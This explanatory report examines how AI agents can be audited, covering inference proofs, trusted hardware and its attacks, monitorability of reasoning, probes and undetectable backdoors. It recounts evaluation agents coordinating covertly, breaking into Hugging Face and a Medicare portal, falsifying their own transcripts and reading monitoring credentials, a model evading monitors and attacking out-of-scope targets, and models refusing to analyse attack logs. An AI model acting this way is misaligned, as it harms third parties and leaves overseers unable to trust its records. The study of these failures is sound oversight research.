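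Proving every call would be expensive, but a provider that keeps the inputs can wait until an auditor asks for a proof. Proving 300 randomly chosen requests of 4,096 tokens with Sable would take about eight hours on one GPU and cost about $19. A provider can also reduce the expense by proving only some of a model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this method to models of up to 70 billion parameters, although its largest test was a single run.

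Long inputs remain a problem. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens, and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384. An agent that works for hours can easily accumulate more than that.

### What the proofs cover

These systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, but ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently from run to run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary server matched the top choice of FlashProve's version at every position. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same token as the original 86.3% of the time. Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

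A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version if it wants to prove its replies exactly, and safety evaluators would need to test that version too. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is trying to prove replies from unmodified servers. The longest time Song reports for a full proof is 450 seconds, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that the proofs hide the weights is still incomplete.

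A proof can establish less than its name implies. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token was the model's most likely continuation of a given text. It can also check every token of a stored reply, but under a looser rule that doesn't require each token to be the most likely one. Solberg, who developed a competing system called Sable, adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a truncated reply would pass as a complete one. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including its random choices and the rule for stopping, but they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and intends Sable for open models and auditors.

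An auditor who relies on such a proof doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker, but does have to trust that the equations describe the model correctly. Sable's arithmetic wraps round to zero at about 2.1 billion, so an equation can hold in that arithmetic but be false for the actual numbers. A provider could use this to change the computation and still produce a proof that passes. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every value.

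The software that checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

The commitment is just a fingerprint, and somebody has to connect it to a known model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights. With a closed model, customers can learn that they are getting the same weights as a safety evaluator did, if both checked proofs against the same commitment.

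### Trusted hardware

A provider can avoid proving each calculation by running the model on a chip that reports what software it has loaded. The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement. It also encrypts the memory the software uses, so that the server's owner can't read or change the contents.
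3. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved software.

The random number stops a provider from reusing an old attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends the method to AI chips. The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the server encrypts the connection between them. The GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass the check.

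Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, because the chip runs the ordinary model without generating a proof. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and the measured software. The measurement must cover the model's weights as well as the software, since a program that loads any file the operator gives it would otherwise have the same measurement whichever model it ran.

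An attestation describes the software at start-up and doesn't establish what happened afterwards. If an approved agent obeys a malicious instruction in a document it reads, the measurement still matches because the agent's software hasn't changed.

TRACE is an attempt to turn attestation into a standard record of what an agent did. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that a TRACE record links the hardware environment to the software that ran, the policies in force, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used. TRACE combines existing internet standards for the format of such claims and the roles of the parties who make and check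 them with a draft standard for publishing records in a transparency log.

OPAQUE's chief executive said that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". If the log writer runs inside the measured software, TRACE can provide good evidence that the approved program wrote the record and that the operator didn't alter it. That would also rule out a secretly modified harness, like the version of aider that Dai and colleagues altered to write false records. But the record is complete only if the agent can't act outside the measured environment. The specification's reference software had almost 135,000 downloads within ten weeks of its release, though this doesn't measure how many firms use it.

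Published attacks have weakened the assumption that the chip's secrets are safe. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two practical attacks on trusted hardware that require physical access to the server. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. Someone with such a key could forge a statement that approved software was running. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to how current chips encrypt memory and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

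Needing physical access makes an attack much harder for a distant intruder or the agent itself, but not for the operator, who owns the server. A regulator who distrusts the operator therefore also needs control over who can touch the machines. Physical security doesn't stop every attack, however. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one that used only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

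### Records of training

A developer may also want to prove how it produced the weights. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves the weights at regular points during training. An auditor repeats some of the steps between those points and checks that they lead from one set of weights to the next. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging such a record would take as much work as training the model.

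Other researchers soon found ways to forge these proofs with less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) identified further weaknesses and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theoretical understanding of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a version that withstands forgery as an open problem.

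Cryptographic proofs of training avoid this weakness but are very slow to produce. They can show that each update used the weights and data to which the developer had committed, so they also serve as proofs of training data. VeriLoRA, a system that Xia and colleagues examine, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

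An unbroken chain of such proofs from the starting weights to the final ones would rule out undisclosed training in between. The data commitments are only hashes and don't reveal what the data contained, so an auditor would have to examine the data separately for anything harmful.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove only how well the finished model performs on test inputs chosen by the auditor. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training. For an input of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds with models of slightly over a billion parameters and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. A developer could have reached the same performance with different training data, so the proof doesn't establish which data was used.

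### What a correct proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof that model M received Chen's request for the budget summary and wrote "email Chen, file 7c2e" would leave three things about the agent unproven.

The proof identifies the model as M, so an auditor can apply earlier test results for M, but those results may be wrong or may not cover the situation the agent meets next. The proof itself doesn't show that M is safe, because it would have been just as valid if M had written an instruction to send the file to a newspaper.

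It also doesn't show that anyone carried out the instruction. The harness could ignore the instruction or send a different file, so the auditor still needs the mail gateway's record of what was sent.

A proof about one computation doesn't show that nothing else ran. The firm could have used a second copy of M, or another model, without logging its outputs. To rule this out, an auditor would need to account for the activity of every chip that could have run either. Harack, Trager and colleagues studied this problem for agreements between states in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that inspectors can't yet verify rules about the computations in a data centre, but think this could become possible within a few years if governments install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides have checked.

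## What investigators could establish from logs in the 2026 incidents

The largest test so far of what an agent's logs can show came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent exploits a specified software flaw and retrieves a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials that other people had exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. In its technical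 report, OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that was running with reduced safeguards.

### An outside reading of the records

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI.

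The investigators had two main records. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each contained the actions and written reasoning from one agent's run, and many were millions of tokens long. The other was a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible.

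By combining the two records, the investigators could also see how the agents had organised themselves, which no single transcript could show. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The investigators also searched every transcript for agents that tried to warn a person. They found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did.

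The logs didn't establish why many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was. They also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. That conclusion depends partly on the agents' recorded reasoning, which may not reliably reflect their motives.

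### Estimating what was missing

The investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the board. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the point where an agent had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and it couldn't trace the last one.

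From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' working environments reset and erased recent history, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with the first result.

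This method can measure coverage only for activity that left a message on the board. Most of the transcripts came from a search for runs that mentioned the board. A smaller set came from an earlier search for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Agents also communicated through other channels, including outside file-sharing services. The investigators believe these channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

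The same check had exposed a much larger gap earlier. On the first two visits, the investigators had only the smaller set of about 285 transcripts, and they could trace just 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the larger set for the third visit.

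The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the second visit, they would have reported that their evidence was incomplete but missed the falsification, one of the most important facts about it.

### Falsified entries and other limits

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents falsified tool calls to mislead an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

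The investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsification, since successful tampering might leave no trace. They argue that this is unlikely because agents that had progressed from simple tests to undetectable changes would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and the investigators found none. The argument is reasonable, but their automated search missed some of the obvious cases, which weakens the evidence from its failure to find intermediate ones.

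As in the Hearsay experiments, these entries were already false when the system recorded them, so a hash chain wouldn't have exposed them.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw agents try this earlier and fail, and they think major changes are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. A checkpoint from 13 July, held by an outside party, would have shown whether anyone altered the older messages afterwards.

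Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. Investigators therefore can't assume that the agents were unable to reach the monitoring data, although reading the credentials doesn't show that they interfered with the tool.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. It was accurate in most cases, but they expect the reconstructed times to include some undetected errors.

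OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation:

- It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems.
- The agreed questions left out how well its safeguards had worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.
- The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it themselves, and they had no access to the research model behind most of the attack.
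- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The investigators state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The investigation is strong evidence about the attack if an auditor trusts OpenAI to hand over its records honestly. The coverage estimate is less helpful to an auditor who doesn't, because OpenAI supplied both of the records that the investigators compared. Hugging Face held a third record, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own side.

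### Using AI to read the logs

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages and checked what they could.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

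The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case this biased its analysis in the agents' favour. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

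Using a different model was also difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first tried two Anthropic models on its attack logs, and both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. According to The Record, Hugging Face complained that usage rules had held up its investigation but not the attacker. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into similar filters and could continue only because OpenAI turned them off. An outside investigator who depends on a commercial model may therefore need permission from its developer, which in the METR and Redwood investigation was also the company being investigated.

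Cost limits how many transcripts anyone can read this closely. The investigators spent roughly $300 of credits per transcript, though a routine check would cost far less, because these transcripts were unusually long and the investigators searched them repeatedly. But a large developer may have billions of runs on record, and even at one dollar each, reading a billion would cost a billion dollars. Any review on that scale has to start with a cheap filter that picks out the runs worth reading. A filter of this kind selected the first 285 transcripts and missed most of the relevant activity.

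### How long it took to identify the agents

OpenAI had evidence of trouble before the attack began. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged network scanning, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed under the agents' traffic, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

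Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These matches linked the attack to OpenAI's agents.

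A second case took much longer. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal evaluation broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

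| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first ran code or gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| The victim detected the intrusion itself | Yes | No |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | About 11 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from intrusion to notification | 9 days | 84 days |

The biggest difference is that Hugging Face noticed the attack and had records that OpenAI could match with its own, whereas in the Medicare case nobody outside OpenAI was looking. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's records of the run were good enough to identify the breach, but about 54 days passed before anyone examined them. Better logging wouldn't have shortened the other 30 days,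 which passed after OpenAI had found the breach.

OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. This proves that the model didn't access them only if OpenAI's log captured everything the agent did on the portal. Services Australia checked part of the account itself and had confirmed by 15 September that the flaw in the portal existed. That confirmed how the agent could have entered, but not everything it had read. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists three other Australian agencies whose systems OpenAI's agents may also have affected, though this was unconfirmed when the article appeared.

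### Reading logs as part of every evaluation

Both incidents began in runs that a developer itself had started. In May 2026, before either incident, Kirgis and colleagues argued that evaluators should read logs routinely, because a score can't show how an agent earned it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, for example, didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target, and submitting one would have earned full marks for an attack that never took place.

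Reading logs can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers under an airline's policy. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, had AI judges read the logs, and checked each case by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty: nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

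Those two averages imply that the models reliably completed under 2% of the removed tasks. The evidence that these tasks were unfair comes from the logs and manual checks, which let the researchers distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. The doubled average alone doesn't show this, because removing half the tasks in a test roughly doubles the average whenever nearly everyone fails that half, even if the tasks are fair.

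They also found that two models with similar scores could behave differently. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are old models, but a company choosing between them would not have learned this from their scores.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The July attack partly supports this reply. A better benchmark would have checked how agents obtained their flags and had fewer impossible tasks (ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way). But it is hard to imagine a designer anticipating that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through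 a package server.

Another objection is that only results matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still shown its ability. Kirgis and colleagues answer that an evaluation is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. Success through a shortcut that exists only in the test may not carry over, and a dangerous step along the way might do real damage in deployment.

The hardest objection to answer is that reading logs at scale requires AI judges, which are expensive and make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently. They add that reading a few logs closely often reveals more than paying for extra runs.

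The July investigation gives this reply only partial support. The investigators couldn't have covered the material without AI readers. Their searches were also the narrow kind that Kirgis and colleagues have in mind, each looking for one behaviour in one stretch of transcript. Even so, the search for tampering missed several falsified tool calls, including some by the agent that had started the main message board. Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring such errors by having people label a separate sample of logs and comparing the results. The investigators had time only for spot checks, so they can say that their count of falsified transcripts is probably too low, but not by how much.

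## What recorded reasoning and internal activity show about intent

An accurate log can show that an agent told a client something false, but not whether the agent meant to mislead. Wijk and colleagues relied partly on agents' written reasoning to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Some researchers therefore want audit trails to include a system's reasoning as well as its actions.

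An anonymous commenter proposed an early version of this in an online discussion that began in 2014. The AI would supply complete traces of its computation. An auditor would choose branches at random and check whether the conclusions followed from the data and whether the choices served the AI's stated goal. The AI couldn't predict which branches the auditor would choose, so it couldn't safely falsify any of them.

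The proposal assumed an AI that reasons in readable steps, such as updates to the probability of a hypothesis, and has an explicit goal to compare those steps with. It also assumed that faking a trace would take a detectable amount of extra work. Another participant objected that nobody could follow millions of interacting processes, even with the help of software. Language models raise a more basic problem. They perform billions of multiplications for each token. A proof of inference can show that every one is correct, but no single multiplication has a meaning that an auditor could compare with a goal.

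### Chain of thought

Language models produce a readable record called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the text can serve as working memory. But the text is an output of the computation, and it may leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer.

Researchers call recorded reasoning faithful if its steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect some behaviour, such as cheating on a test, more accurately than a simple baseline would. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other. An agent might give a false reason for sending a file but also mention the suspicious document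 that prompted it to do so, which is enough for a monitor to detect the behaviour. Its reasoning might also be faithful but too technical for the monitor to judge.

Researchers often confuse a model's recorded reasoning with its internal activity. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

An auditor also needs to know whether the log contains the raw reasoning or a provider's summary of it, a distinction Li and colleagues make. The summary may omit doubts and reversals that a monitor would need to see.

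### Testing whether the text reveals an influence

One way to test faithfulness is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and paraphrased it. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks. Models trained to reason at length have since done better, though *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that they still aren't entirely faithful.

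Another common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* gives models a score that combines faithfulness with how fully they write out their reasoning. For this hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%, though both models are now old.

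Even a perfect record of one run may not show whether the hint caused the answer, because that depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and that run isn't in the log. The requirement to act the same when unwatched has the same problem. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of runs with the hint and 30% without it. The hint then caused at least half of the A answers in the hinted runs. It could have caused all of them, if it also pushed the model to another answer in every run that would have produced A without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that researchers usually can't identify which outcomes an intervention caused from the outcomes they observe.

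METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that safety monitoring doesn't need a model's written reasoning to be completely faithful. The paper treats this reasoning as a scratchpad for work that requires memory or planning, instead of as the model's account of itself. METR gave models questions that the models couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. It found that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use.

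This is encouraging because the most harmful plans would presumably be complicated. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports the first demonstrations that monitoring can fail even when the model needs the text to reach its answer. METR's result also covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing, and those become fewer as models improve.

### When the monitor fails

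Li and colleagues tested a jury of three OpenAI models as a monitor. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek looked for security flaws in code, and the jury labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even a reference answer. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time on 59 new cases, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

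In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three jurors accepted the claim, but it was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character. Across this model and two larger ones, the jury labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". A second human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the first, and much more than the jury did. The samples are small, and a stronger jury might do better, but neither missing records nor unfaithful reasoning caused the failure.

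A second experiment had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of the model's internal activity did not isolate a compact cause. The monitor's success is weak evidence that the reasoning was useful, because a rule that used only the final answers did equally well.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested the default behaviour of several leading models. They scored whether a person could follow the models' reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both, but the researchers warned that their method doesn't test models that deliberately evade monitoring.

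A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

In the tests behind this statement, Astra performed a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the monitor had to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results as a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

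$$\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72, one that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and usually when it saw the actions as well. Much of the gap arose because Astra writes less and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. The gap closed in some tests when the researchers compared longer texts of equal length, but it remained in others. In one set of health questions where it remained, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that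 opinion. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of this to flaws in the tests.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead a monitor, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of this ability, but is fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly during training didn't produce it.

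Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra could solve maths problems this way that take a human expert about half an hour, about ten times as long as those Sol could manage.

OpenAI says in its defence that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. That applies to the evasion results but not to the drop in g-mean², which also appeared when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, but this claim depends on tests that Astra may have recognised as tests. Finally, OpenAI says it found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

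Fortune (2026) also describes a concern about Astra's design. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. OpenAI is confident that this design didn't cause the rise in controllability. The experts Fortune interviewed worried more that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

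### Evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often references to a possible test appear in a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra over three days and found such references in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. For GPT-5.5, the figure at the high setting was 27.7%.

In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Despite this difference, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide little evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and the testing period was short.

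A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and let $a$ be the share of test runs in which it does suspect one. Then

$$\text{rate when unsuspecting} = \frac{\text{rate observed in tests}}{1-a}$$

If $a$ is 50%, the 0.17% that Apollo observed becomes 0.34%, which is still low, but if $a$ is 99%, it becomes 17%. Nobody knows $a$, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of outputs from each of six open models. The models may rarely have recognised the test, or may have recognised it more often but rarely mentioned it.

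Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are simulated, these attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI hasn't yet determined how much this belief affects Astra's behavior.

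OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning suggested awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, a far smaller share than in Apollo's runs. After OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better only if the models did not suspect a test in most of the remaining runs.

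### Recording internal activations

A developer could also record the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each token. Activations are part of the computation itself, so they can't misdescribe it the way the chain of thought can.

Recorded activations take up a lot of space. A model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces about half a megabyte per token, or 490 gigabytes for a run of a million tokens. An auditor who has the weights and the complete text doesn't need to store the activations, because running the text through the model again reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. Li and colleagues collected their activations in this way. A signed copy is therefore most useful to an auditor who isn't allowed to have the weights.

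To get meaning from activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that looks for one feature. For a list of activations $a$, a typical probe calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from examples already labelled, say, as honest or deceptive, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the feature is present.

Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the model's security analysis contained steps such as identifying a flaw. Given one analysis with the step and one without, the probes ranked them correctly 84% to 98% of the time. However, classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have detected what the model had just read.

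The researchers then removed the activity that one probe measured. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed activity in random directions. This is some evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, that the activity helped cause the verdict. But with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.051$).

A probe can also fail on unfamiliar material. EleutherAI, a research group, tested five probes as lie detectors, and each gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset unlike its training data, tending to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. EleutherAI adds that many of the lies in its tests were false factual claims, which a checker can identify without knowing the speaker's intent.

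A signature on an activation log can prove that nobody changed the numbers, but the conclusion that the model intended to deceive depends on the probe and on how people labelled its training examples. A better probe could later give a different result from the same signed file. Activations recorded during important decisions are therefore worth keeping, because future auditors may be able to interpret them better.

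*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that methods based on internal activity are more promising than those that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Developers may be tempted to train models against such detectors. Cundy reports in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that this can produce either honest models or ones that deceive in 80% of their responses, depending largely on the detector's accuracy.

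### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer could also hide behaviour in a model on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that no efficient test can detect some kinds of hidden behaviour. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model is as accurate as an honestly trained one, but anyone with a secret key can get an application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

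The proof comes in two versions:

| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | Run the model on any input | Read all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds, one based on random Fourier features and one a random network with a single hidden layer |
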